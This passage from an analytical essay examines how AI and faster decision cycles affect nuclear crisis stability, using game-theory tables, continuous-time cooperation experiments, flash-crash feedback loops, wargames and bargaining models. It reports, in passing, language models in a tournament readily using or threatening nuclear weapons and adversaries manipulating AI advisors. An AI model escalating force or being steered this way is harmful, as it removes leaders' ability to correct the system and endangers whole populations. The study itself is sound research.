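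Fear multiplies when it makes people nervous. A nervous man with a gun frightens a burglar, whose fright makes the man more nervous. Schelling showed that an imperfect warning system, which can confuse attacking planes with seagulls, can have the same effect on calm governments. A government that comes to think an attack is more likely will accept weaker evidence of one. It will then miss fewer real attacks but have more false alarms, any of which could lead it to attack. This puts its rival in more danger and gives the rival a reason to accept weaker evidence too.

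Suppose each side's chance of attacking by mistake is five percentage points plus half the chance it assigns to its rival doing the same. The two chances push each other up until both reach 10%. If faster weapons leave less time to check an alarm, each side reacts more strongly, adding four-fifths of the rival's chance instead of half, and both chances rise to 25%. With the slow first strike in the table, the threshold for attacking deliberately is 60%, so neither side would do so at that level. But the fast strike also lowers the threshold to below 25%, so both would.

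A government can make itself less safe by acquiring a fast first strike, even if it never intends to strike first. Schelling compares rivals in this position to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their joint vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they cannot do business.

### The race to shorten decision cycles

A government that fears a fast attack can try to decide faster by spending less time reviewing a warning, or by letting officers or machines respond without asking the leaders. If the attack would land before the leaders could understand the warning, only delegation allows a response in time.

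Researchers began to examine this danger before language models became capable advisors. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) noted that the effect of autonomous weapons on peace had received little systematic attention. Michael Horowitz's 2019 article "When Speed Kills" was an early statement of the argument. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* describes a talk in which he focused on how autonomous weapons can operate faster and reduce human control over battlefield choices. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, he has also pointed out that a country that fights at machine speed can win a war faster but can also lose it faster.

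In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz writes that fear of a quick defeat could push governments towards launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before the incoming weapons land. It could also push them towards pre-delegation, in which leaders authorise commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Other fast weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, create similar pressure. In his view, AI adds the temptation to trust an algorithm's judgement too much just as events speed up.

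The next table shows why both sides might shorten their reviews even though each would prefer that neither did. It gives one government's risk of a catastrophic war in a crisis, again with invented numbers. A shorter review raises a side's chance of attacking by mistake from 1% to 2%. The danger of a surprise attack depends on which side is faster.

| Length of review | Own mistake | Rival's mistake | Surprise attack by rival | Total risk |
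|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep a long review | 1% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Only this government shortens it | 2% | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| Only the rival shortens it | 1% | 2% | 6% | 9% |
| Both shorten it | 2% | 2% | 2% | 6% |

A government that shortens its review cuts its risk from 4% to 3% if its rival keeps a long review, and from 9% to 6% if its rival has shortened its own. Both governments therefore shorten their reviews, and each ends up with a risk of 6% instead of the 4% it would face if both kept long reviews.

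Both sides would benefit from an agreement to keep the longer reviews, but they would find it hard to enforce. Schelling observed that the danger depends largely on how long leaders will wait to be sure and what risks they will accept in an emergency. A rival can count missiles by satellite, but it cannot observe either of these that way. The settings of an AI warning system would be equally hard to see.

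The race depends on the values in the column for surprise attacks. If each side's forces could survive a first strike, those values would be close to zero, and a shorter review would only add mistakes. A government would then do best to keep its long review whatever its rival did. This is consistent with *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, in which Horowitz expects states that are more confident in their second-strike forces (the weapons they could still use after an attack) to take fewer dangerous risks with AI.

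Governments may be reluctant to delegate to AI, because leaders want to keep control over escalation and armed forces want weapons that work and obey. In 2016 the general in charge of American nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21, partly because it would carry nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, France and China have all said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions, but Russia has not. Even a government that made this promise in peacetime might break it in a crisis if it feared losing its missiles within the hour.

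### When the rival can answer at once

In the early 1990s American airlines began using a computer system that let them change fares quickly and watch each other's. The US Justice Department found that this helped them keep prices high and cost consumers up to $2 billion. An airline that cut its fares could expect its rivals to match them almost immediately, so it had little to gain. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, tested whether fast reactions encourage cooperation more generally.

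In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. If they play once, theory predicts that both will defect. The prediction is the same if they play a known number of times, because neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

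This argument fails in continuous time, where players can switch at any moment. They can't reason backwards from a last round, because there is always another moment before the end. In 1989 Leo Simon and Maxwell Stinchcombe showed that, if players rule out strategies that can only hurt them, the only stable outcome in games like this is cooperation throughout. Roy Radner had already found that a player in a long game loses very little by cooperating until the other defects. But under different assumptions, James Bergin and Bentley MacLeod found that almost any pattern could be stable, including constant defection. So in theory fast players can cooperate, but they won't necessarily do so.

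Friedman and Oprea had students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, play a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds at a time, each time with a new anonymous partner. While both cooperated, each earned 10 points a minute. A player who defected alone earned 14 or 18, depending on the version, and the partner earned nothing. If both defected, each earned 4 or 8. One group could switch at any time and saw their partners' choices immediately. A second group played eight rounds of 7.5 seconds. A third group learned their partners' choices only at the end of the minute.

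| Version of the game | Median share of time both cooperated | Range across the four sets of payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous time | 89% | 81% to 93% |
| Eight rounds | 25% | 0% to 75% |
| One-shot | 0% | 0% |

Players in continuous time had little to gain from surprise because their partners typically answered a defection in about 0.6 seconds. With payoffs of 18 for a lone defector and 4 for mutual defection, a player who defected halfway through the one-minute game gained about 0.08 points before the partner reacted. If both then kept defecting, the player lost about 2.9 points over the rest of the minute. When the game was split into eight rounds, the advantage lasted a whole round and was worth one point. When each player made only a single choice, it was worth 8 points, and the partner could not retaliate.

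Friedman and Oprea turned this reasoning into a formula for the median share of time that both players cooperate:

1 − √2 × *x* / (10 − *y*) × *τ*

Here *x* is what a lone defector earns, *y* is what each earns if both defect, and *τ* is the time it takes to react, as a fraction of the whole game. When *x* is 18 and *y* is 4, the formula gives 96% in continuous time, where the students reached 89%, and 47% with eight rounds, where they reached 50%. When the experimenters varied the number of rounds, cooperation never developed with two or four rounds, and with 60 it was close to the level in continuous time. The formula relies on simplifying assumptions that Friedman and Oprea admit they cannot fully justify, but it fitted these later results well.

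In a crisis, *τ* would be the time a hostile move goes unanswered. If AI helps each side notice and answer such moves sooner, and each move does only a little harm before the other side responds, fast advisors on both sides should make restraint easier to maintain. The pre-emption threshold suggests the opposite, although both conclusions depend on how much a side can gain before its rival responds.

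### What happens near the end

Even in continuous time, cooperation collapsed just before the minute was up. Students who defected once usually did so with less than three seconds left, about four times their reaction time. If the same ratio held in a crisis, which is only a guess, two governments that need six hours to answer each other would face about a day of danger before a deadline. Cutting their reaction time to one hour would reduce the danger period to about four hours.

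*Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2015) looked more closely at how the game ends. The 240 participants, mostly students at the University of Bologna, could switch about six times a second. Some games lasted exactly 20 or 60 seconds. Others could stop at any moment and lasted 20 or 60 seconds on average.

| Length and ending | Median cooperation rate, all games |
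|---|---|
| 60 seconds, fixed end | 84% |
| 60 seconds on average, random end | 85% |
| 20 seconds, fixed end | 79% |
| 20 seconds on average, random end | 47% |

In the long games with a fixed end, experienced players reached a median of 91%, much like the students in California. These players also learned to put off their final defection, whereas players in games with separate rounds usually learn to defect earlier. A known deadline was therefore less damaging than the usual theory suggests.

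The worst results came from short games with an unpredictable end. Bigoni and colleagues attribute this to slow learning. When games vary randomly in length, players find it harder to tell which strategy works better, so they take longer to give up a bad one. A fast international crisis could also be short and end without notice. Its leaders would have no practice games, whereas the California students needed about a dozen before their behaviour settled. AI advisors could practise in millions of simulated crises, but only against a guess at how the real rival behaves.

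These experiments leave out the main danger in a nuclear crisis, a disarming strike meant to prevent the other side from retaliating. A student who defected cost the partner a few cents at most and could not stop the partner from retaliating.

### A blockade, a cyber operation and a disarming strike

Fast responses protect the peace when the victim of a hostile move can see it, can still respond, and can return to cooperating afterwards. The last condition lets the two sides recover from a mistake or a test of resolve. In an experiment with students in California, those who defected before the final ten seconds went back to cooperating in 82% of cases. If a first move is hidden, permanent or disabling, the threshold for pre-emption is a better guide to the incentive to strike first.

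| Move | Can the attacker undo it? | Can the victim see it at once? | Can the victim still answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber operation | Often | Often not | Usually, unless it disables command systems |
| Disarming strike | No | Only once it has begun | Only with forces that survive |

A blockade most closely resembles the continuous-time game. In 1962 Kennedy could move the interception line or let a tanker through, and Khrushchev could hold his ships back. Each could see the other's moves within hours. Faster analysis on both sides would have shortened that delay without giving either much reason to act first. That would change if one side laid mines or sank a ship, or if the ships enforcing the blockade could also attack the rival's missiles.

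A cyber operation can resemble either kind of game. Engineers can often restore a disabled network, but the attacker depends on secret access, and the victim may take weeks to identify the attacker. The attacker also has a reason to act soon, because the defender could repair the flaw it plans to exploit. AI would discourage surprise attacks if it identified intruders within minutes, but encourage them if it found more flaws to exploit.

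Governments already use cyber operations alongside military force. The United States has acknowledged using them in its 2025 attack on Iranian nuclear sites and against Venezuela in January 2026, according to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Most cyber operations do far less damage than a missile strike, but they are not necessarily less tempting, because the threshold depends on the ratio between the losses, not their size. If striking first means a loss of 1 and being struck first means a loss of 5, the threshold is 20%, the same as for the fast first strike with losses of 20 and 100. However, the victim of a minor operation can usually wait and investigate.

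Secrecy could also lead both sides to expect to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already broken into its systems. Even a perfect analysis of the visible forces would not correct the mistake, because the advisors would have the balance of power wrong.

In a disarming strike, the attacker tries to destroy the rival's nuclear forces before they can retaliate. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) warn that conventional weapons and other non-nuclear means might now prevent or limit retaliation, which could create an incentive to strike first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that autonomous weapons could knock out nuclear weapons and the systems that command them especially quickly.

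A rival that loses nearly all of its missiles can still retaliate with the rest. If it has 20 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one independently, the chance of destroying all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Even at 99% for each launcher, at least one would survive about one time in five. Schelling made a similar point about bombers, arguing that 200 that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10% chance of survival.

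The independence assumption matters a great deal. If one cyberattack could cut all 20 launchers off from their commanders, they might all fail together, and having 20 would offer little protection. Attacks on command systems are therefore more worrying than better tracking of individual launchers. Some states also use the same networks for conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack on an ordinary headquarters could look like the start of a disarming strike.

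Tracking mobile launchers and submarines is difficult. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz explains that an attacker would have to follow every mobile launcher at the same time, pass the locations to its own weapons and hit the launchers before they moved. Drones looking for submarines have limited power and communicate poorly under water, and monitoring even a known chokepoint would take a great many sensors. These limits come partly from batteries and physics, so better AI alone would not remove them.

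Leaders act on what they believe about a first strike. Horowitz expects people to overrate a new military technology at first and underrate it later. While the technology is overrated, a government might overestimate what its own strike could achieve, or its rival might fear a strike that would fail. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire. An honest AI advisor could help by telling its leaders that their missiles are safer than they think. It would have much more trouble reassuring the rival, which has no reason to believe it.

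### Automating the threat

A government that doubts its missiles would survive a first strike can also try to guarantee that they will be used. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes how new weapons, by leaving less time to respond, may lead a state to automate its retaliation in case an attack cripples its command system. If the rival is convinced that retaliation would follow, striking first becomes much less attractive. In the earlier example, certain retaliation might lower the value of a first strike from −20 to −90, which would raise the rival's threshold from 20% to 90%. But a false alarm could then start a nuclear war without anyone deciding to.

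The Soviet Union built a partly automated nuclear command system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the leadership, it would pass launch authority to lower-ranking officers. Experts still disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. Its purpose was defensive, to ensure that the country could retaliate even if its leaders were dead.

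*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that a state could also use automation to get its way in a crisis. Suppose Russia invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO defended Estonia. NATO might not believe the threat, because carrying it out would invite nuclear retaliation. If a computer controlled the launch, Russia's leaders could claim that they had given up the chance to back down, which would make the threat more believable.

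A survey experiment tested how members of the British parliament and the general public would respond to an automated Russian threat. Respondents found the threat more credible when it was automated and were more willing to give in. The experiment does not show that such a threat would work in practice. Respondents read that the automated system existed, while a real government would have to convince a suspicious rival that it had switched the system on and could not switch it off. Choosing an answer in a survey is also much easier than abandoning an ally. But a leader could be tempted to automate a threat without proof that it works, and an AI advisor asked how to make a threat credible could well suggest it.

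The side that first commits itself to a threat has the advantage, because the other must then choose between retreat and catastrophe. Speed therefore creates a second race, to make a threat irrevocable before the rival does. Schelling wrote that a war could begin this way, if both sides commit to positions from which neither will back down. Governments that need days to make such a commitment have time to notice what the other is doing. If both could do it within minutes, each might commit before learning that the other had.

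## How automated responses could escalate faster than leaders can step in

A crisis can also escalate without either government deciding to strike first or make an irrevocable threat. This happens when both sides have systems that automatically respond to each of the other's moves with a slightly stronger one. If the responses come within seconds, the exchange may be far along before any leader hears of it.

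### How a loop grows or dies out

Imagine two rivals' drones patrol the same strait. One side's drones fly closer to get better pictures. The other side's defence software classifies the approach as hostile and switches on a missile-guidance radar. Such radars often come on shortly before a launch, so the first side's software jams it. The second side's software classifies the jamming as the start of an attack and sends up more drones, which the first side's software classifies as a new threat. Both systems have followed their instructions, and each government could truthfully say it had only responded.

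This is a feedback loop, in which a system's output becomes part of its input. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, notes that such loops can amplify or dampen behaviour and can lead to military conflicts as well as financial crashes.

Suppose each reply is *k* times as strong as the move before it. If the opening move has strength 1, the *n*th reply has strength *k*^*n*.

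| *k* | Strength after nine replies | Time at one reply a day | Time at one reply a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 10.6 | Nine days | Nine minutes |
| 1.0 | 1 | Nine days | Nine minutes |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | Nine days | Nine minutes |

At either pace, the loop grows when *k* is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. The pace determines whether people can change *k* in time. If leaders in the slow version notice the trend after three days and order milder replies, so that *k* drops from 1.3 to 0.8, the strength peaks at 2.2 and falls to about 0.6 by the ninth day. To get the same result in the fast version, they would have to notice the trend, agree on a response and send out new orders within three minutes.

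People often need longer than that just to find out what has gone wrong. Paul Scharre gives two examples in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The Apollo 13 astronauts and ground controllers took 17 minutes to find the source of their strange instrument readings. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve was stuck open. Neither team had an enemy trying to mislead it. With one reply a minute and *k* at 1.3, 17 minutes is enough for an 87-fold rise.

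The ratio of each response to the move it answers, *k*, can exceed 1 even if neither government wants escalation. If each side's sensors overstate the rival's moves by 10%, and each side replies with 20% more than it perceives in order to deter the next move, *k* is 1.1 × 1.2, or 1.32. If the two sides' ratios differ, the responses keep growing only if the product of the ratios is above 1, so one side can stop the escalation alone. But if its rival answers every move with one and a half times as much, that side would have to answer with less than two-thirds as much, which might look like weakness.

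*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), in the AI Incident Database, describes a harmless loop of this kind between two booksellers' programs pricing an out-of-print textbook on Amazon. Once a day, one program set its price at 0.9983 times its competitor's, and the other then set its own at 1.270589 times the first. This raised both prices by about 27% a day, until the more expensive copy cost over $23 million and somebody noticed. Its price then fell to about $135. A climb from $135 to the peak would have taken about 51 days, or less than a minute at one round a second. The sellers apparently had weeks to step in, but people can use that time only if someone is watching the loop.

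Programs that react to each other can also learn restraint. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports that after German petrol stations began adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017, profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. The programs had probably learned not to undercut each other. That is bad for drivers, but the military equivalent would be two defence systems learning not to attack each other.

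The model treats *k* as fixed, but in a real confrontation it would change with the stakes, the remaining forces and the leaders' mood. It might also depend on speed. A reply made within seconds rests on less evidence, which could make it harsher. But a side that expects an instant reply has less to gain from a hostile move, as in the fast games that students played in California. Speed could therefore affect whether a loop grows, but only by changing how the two sides respond.

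### Thirteen minutes on the stock market

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within 36 minutes. The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a contract whose value follows an index of 500 large companies. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) combines the official account with its own analysis of the trading records.

| Time in New York | What happened |
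|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts, and the price falls by 5.1% |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders are down to less than 1% of their level that morning, and the exchange's software halts trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes after five seconds, and the price soon starts to recover |
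| 2:51 | The program stops selling |
| 3:08 | The price is almost back to where it was before the fall |

The fund's program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts that the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains that the program's own sales increased that number, which made it sell faster. As a simplified example, suppose that other traders pass on each contract the program sells, so that it adds *m* contracts to that minute's trading. Ignoring all other trading, the program's sales are then multiplied by 0.09*m* each minute, so they keep growing if *m* is more than about 11.

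According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, fast traders traded about 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. A sale that would normally have taken hours took about 20 minutes.

Accounts differ on how much the program was to blame. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, did not cause the crash but made it worse by trading ahead of slower participants. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and an official at the futures regulator held him partly responsible for the imbalance behind the crash. Scharre concludes that several causes probably combined. The same kind of manipulation could work against automated military systems. Someone who can predict a system's responses can provoke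 the ones he wants, and a third party could do this to two rivals at once.

Software triggered the five-second halt, which worked even though nobody used the time to think the problem through. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the halt, but the exchange completed no trades (IFM, 2011). The fund's program kept selling for more than five minutes afterward, into a rising market. The original selling pressure therefore remained, but other traders had stopped amplifying it, which in the model means that *k* had dropped below 1.

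An automated loop may set off others before it is stopped. The pause covered only the E-mini, and many individual shares kept falling after it ended. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

### Where the comparison with war fails

The exchange could stop everybody at once because it ran the market. Two states at war have, in Scharre's words, "no arbiter to call 'time out'". A government can halt its own systems, but doing so alone leaves its forces exposed to a rival whose systems keep running.

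Markets also tend to correct themselves, because a share that has become far too cheap attracts buyers. In a military exchange, losses usually create pressure for revenge. A price can also return to its old level within half an hour, but a sunken ship and its crew are gone, so stopping the loop does not undo the losses.

A pause also works best when no real event is driving the escalation. An American advisory committee found that the five-second halt worked in May 2010 but warned that so short a pause might not be enough if major news were driving prices down, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. A crisis between armed rivals usually does involve major news. If the loop began with a real attack, both sides would still have good reasons to continue after the pause.

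Other differences make war safer than the comparison with automated trading suggests. Traders have let computers make thousands of decisions a second for years, but no two governments have connected their forces in a similar way. Drones and ships take minutes or days to reach each other, and each side eventually runs out of them.

Cyber operations come closest to the speed of a market. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) reviews propositions about cyber conflict that other scholars collected. According to these, individual engagements move at network speed but campaigns and strategy move more slowly, and states have escalated within cyberspace but not yet out of it. If they are right, something between individual engagements and the cabinet, perhaps the people there, has so far kept *k* below 1.

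### From flash crash to flash war

A flash war is a hypothetical conflict in which automated systems on two sides escalate before people can step in. Scharre compared autonomous weapons with trading programs in his 2016 report, and by 2018 he was using the term "flash war". His *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) uses it and notes that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that markets have.

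In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre described the pressure to keep up with a faster rival. Automated missile defences have existed since at least the 1980s, and he expects machines to take over more of the fighting over the next few decades. He considers human control important for limiting escalation, and said that adding a lot of autonomy to the Cuban missile crisis would have made it "much more brittle". A commander can tell a sailor to defend himself but not to start a war, and expect him to work out what that means. Scharre doubts that an AI system would understand the consequences as well as the sailor would.

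That doubt is weaker for current models, which can follow vague instructions and discuss their consequences. But understanding an instruction does not settle how strong the reply should be, and leaders may deliberately make replies harsher. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a fictional scenario in which governments show toughness during negotiations by writing stricter "red lines" into their drones. Automated clashes become more frequent and eventually spread into a global war. The ending is extreme, but the starting point is realistic because raising *k* in public is an easy way to look determined, and each side may expect the other to back down before it matters.

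### A loop made of advice

An AI advisor cannot launch drones by itself, but leaders who always approve its advice can make its responses effectively automatic. Suppose both sides' advisors recommend replies 1.3 times as strong as the last move, and the leaders take 20 minutes to approve each one. Then *k* is still 1.3, and the moves become ten times as strong in about three hours.

Leaders can prevent this escalation without rejecting most of the advice by sometimes choosing a milder response, which matters more than having a person sign each order. If they approve ten replies in a row, the level of force rises almost fourteenfold. If they approve seven and answer the other three with half the force of the rival's last move, it ends slightly below where it began.

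The American Patriot air-defence system shows how approval can become routine. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado aircraft as a missile. The battery needed human approval to fire. Its operator accepted the identification and authorised the shot, which killed the aircraft's crew. An army investigation criticised Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question". The army then kept its batteries on standby. Nine days later, a battery reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and its operator switched it to ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired and killed an American pilot.

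These two accidents made up 18% of the system's 11 engagements in that war, but neither led to a series of others. Operators saw that something was wrong and stopped firing. No Iraqi system was responding to the Patriots' shots either, so the errors did not start a cycle of fire and return fire.

Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), in *The Machine Beneath*, imagine the same habit at the top of government. In their fictional crisis, American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange in the western Pacific, although the AI can only make recommendations. Leaders might also depend on AI without consulting it themselves. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* points out that leaders get their information and military options from commanders, who will increasingly share their decisions with computers. A president who has never used an AI advisor could therefore be given only options that an AI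 produced.

Two advisors could make each other's errors worse if they were built on similar models. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that programs with similar strategies can all react to the same signal at once, and that this may become a bigger problem if a few leading models make decisions for many users. If both advisors tend to interpret ambiguous moves as hostile, neither side will show the restraint needed to offset the other's suspicion. A rival could also exploit the other side's advisor. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate leading AI systems.

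Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that the superpowers avoided direct war during the Cold War partly because decisions took hours and because each had some room to restrain the smaller allies it armed or deny responsibility for what they did. Kempkey et al. expect autonomous systems and shorter decision times to leave less room for either.

Horowitz suggests in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that people may trust AI less blindly as they gain experience with it. That probably requires seeing it fail, which made participants more careful in the experiment about a North Korean launch.

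### What two wargames found

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a RAND study, describes a wargame in which both people and autonomous systems took part. It reports that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. To signal resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had, much as the governments in the fictional drone war did. The study concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. A system that recognises threats but misses concessions will have a high *k* even if its rules look balanced.

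The game shows that experienced planners can imagine such an escalation and play it out. It does not show how often one would happen, because the researchers had no slower version of the same conflict for comparison. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, a game needs, among other things, controlled variables, a specific hypothesis and enough runs for statistical analysis to count as an experiment. RAND calls its study exploratory and does not claim that it meets that standard.

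In *Algorithmic Stability*, Jensen, Atalan and Macias of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington object that claims about flash wars rest on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative games, and that nobody had tested them. They add that these accounts tend to neglect how AI can calm a crisis by providing better information, which reduces uncertainty.

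In early 2023, researchers ran crisis games with 29 players, all with at least ten years of experience in national security. The players led Green, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange, was in a territorial dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple. The researchers randomly divided the players into two groups. They gave one group an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities and told the other that these capabilities were unknown. The game was otherwise the same for both groups.

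The crisis had three rounds. First, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. Purple then struck an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing about 20 of Orange's personnel and four of Green's advisers. In the last round, Purple launched widespread conventional attacks on Orange and Green and hit Green's satellites and early-warning radars.

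The groups did not differ significantly in overall strategy, the severity of their first responses, which parts of Purple's military network they wanted to attack, or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. Over 60% of players in each group combined several kinds of pressure. Many looked for ways to slow the crisis and talk to Purple's leaders.

The one significant difference came in the third round, when players who did not know what Purple's AI could do chose a more aggressive conventional response, while the informed group preferred limited strikes. The first round hinted at the same pattern. The informed group chose the mildest type of action ten times and the uninformed group four times, while actions of medium severity made up 36% of the informed group's choices and 60% of the uninformed group's. Uncertainty about a rival's AI may therefore raise *k* even if the AI makes no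 errors. But with at least six comparisons, there is about a one in four chance that at least one would look significant by luck.

Some of the players' ideas for slowing events could also have sped them up. The informed group discussed disrupting the part of Purple's network that supported its decisions, to keep Purple from retaliating at machine speed and give people time to respond. Purple might well have taken that as preparation for a larger attack. In the other group, some players worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its AI with outdated information and make its advice worse.

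The result provides little evidence about whether a flash war is possible, because the researchers had scripted Purple's moves to escalate in every round, whatever Green did. The games could therefore measure how people respond to provocation, but not how two sides escalate in response to each other. The researchers also varied only what players knew about Purple's AI. Both groups had the same time and faced the same pace of events, so the games could not test the effect of speed.

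With only 29 players, the study also could not reliably detect small differences. If half the players in one group had chosen a harsh response, around 95% of the other group would have had to do the same for a standard test to reliably detect the difference. The seven-percentage-point effect of hurry on ordinary Americans in the air-strike experiment would have gone unnoticed. CSIS acknowledges that the study needs more players, including more from outside the United States, and a comparison with a rival that has no AI.

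The CSIS researchers also argue that an algorithm trained on past crises would rarely predict war, because wars are rare. That argument fits a forecasting program better than the language models in Payne's tournament, which readily used or threatened nuclear weapons. The researchers add that no senior leader is likely to hand over every decision. This is plausible, but leaders could keep the final say on every decision and still approve whatever the advisor recommends.

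To test this directly, researchers would need two live teams with AI advisors to play the same crisis many times at different speeds. They could then measure how much stronger each reply was than the last, and whether that ratio rose when the teams had less time.

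## How faster exchanges affect the chance of backing down

Milder replies can stop a crisis from growing, but to end it peacefully, at least one government usually has to give something up. Before it does, it has to learn how far the other side will go, find terms both sides can accept, and win support for them from its own officials, allies and public. AI could greatly speed up the search for terms, which is mostly a matter of offers and counteroffers, because two AI advisors could exchange hundreds in an hour. Learning how determined a rival is may take days, and winning support takes as long as people need to consult and persuade each other.

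### What waiting reveals

Governments in a crisis have a reason to exaggerate their determination, because a rival that believes them may give way. Waiting is more convincing than words if it brings substantial losses. Suppose each side in a standoff loses 1 unit a day, counting money, trade and leaders' attention. One type of rival would accept losses of up to 4 units to get its way, and another would accept up to 10. A rival that is still holding out on day five has lost more than 4 units, so it must be the more determined type. The other government can then stop hoping for an easy victory and either offer better terms or back down.

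If the two sides' AI advisors exchange a hundred offers in the first hour, each side has lost only about 0.04 from the standoff. A determined side and a less determined one would both accept that loss, so a hundred refusals are no better evidence of determination than one.

A state can also learn about its rival gradually, because a less determined rival may give up before it has spent the full 4. If the two types are equally likely at first and the less determined one has a 20% chance of quitting each day, a rival that has not quit after three days has about a 66% chance of being the determined type, up from 50%.

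A rival still holding out on day five may not be eager to fight, however. In *Dynamic Screening*, Noam Reich, a political scientist at the University at Buffalo, argues that a government with good prospects in a war has little reason to endure a delay, so it attacks early. One with poor prospects concedes early because it fears that its rival will attack. Moderately determined governments negotiate longest. Waiting can therefore reassure each side that the other would rather not fight, and a crisis that lasts a few hours leaves little time for this. But a long crisis may never end, because in Reich's model both sides can reach a point where they want neither to concede nor to start a war.

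A government in a hurry can spend the full amount at once. If it spends 5 in the first hour, its rival learns as much as it would have learned by day five. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to show that he is serious. He can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, or tie his hands with a public commitment that he would suffer for breaking. AI could speed up the planning of a mobilisation, though the troops would still have to travel. Mobilising also improves a state's chances of winning the war, as Slantchev points out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005). A rival that fears a fast first strike may therefore mistake a show of seriousness for preparation for an attack.

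Diplomatic statements can sometimes be informative even when making them carries no direct penalty. In *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, Trager uses a model to show that a state can appear more determined by demanding more, provided that both sides share the benefits of avoiding war and a high demand might fail. A compromise offer has the opposite effect, because it suggests that the state would concede even more. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, he describes German diplomats who conveyed their country's position to Russia through private, noncommittal statements, which most theories imply is impossible. Quick offers might therefore reveal something about resolve through what each side asks for, but repeating them a hundred times would add little.

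### When quick offers prevent a war

Two governments can settle without knowing exactly how determined the other is if one makes an offer that even a very determined rival would accept. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008), in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, show that this is easier when offers follow each other quickly.

In the model, two states divide something worth 1, such as a territory. The dissatisfied state has a share *q*. It would win a war with probability *p* at a cost *c*, so war is worth *p* − *c* to it, which is more than its current share. War would cost the satisfied state *c*ₛ, so it would rather let its rival have up to *p* + *c*ₛ than fight. It does not know whether its rival's cost of war is high or low, and a low cost makes the rival more determined. The two states take turns making offers, starting with the satisfied state, and either can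 attack at any time.

In many earlier models, the dissatisfied state either accepts the first offer or goes to war. In this one it may also refuse, live with *q* for another round and make a counteroffer. The best it can hope for is *p* + *c*ₛ from the next round on. Whether that is worth waiting for depends on its discount factor, *δ*, which is the value it puts today on a payoff of 1 in the next round. Waiting is at least as good as fighting when:

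(1 − *δ*)*q* + *δ*(*p* + *c*ₛ) ≥ *p* − *c*

The determined type, with the low cost of war, is the most tempted to fight. Peaceful bargaining is therefore possible for both types if:

*δ* ≥ (*p* − *c*<sub>low</sub> − *q*) / (*p* + *c*ₛ − *q*)

Suppose the dissatisfied state has 10% of the territory and would win a war half the time. War would cost it 0.1 or 0.2, and would cost its rival 0.2. The discount factor must then be at least 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. If the dissatisfied state's leader values each day at 90% of the day before, whether he is patient enough depends on the time between offers.

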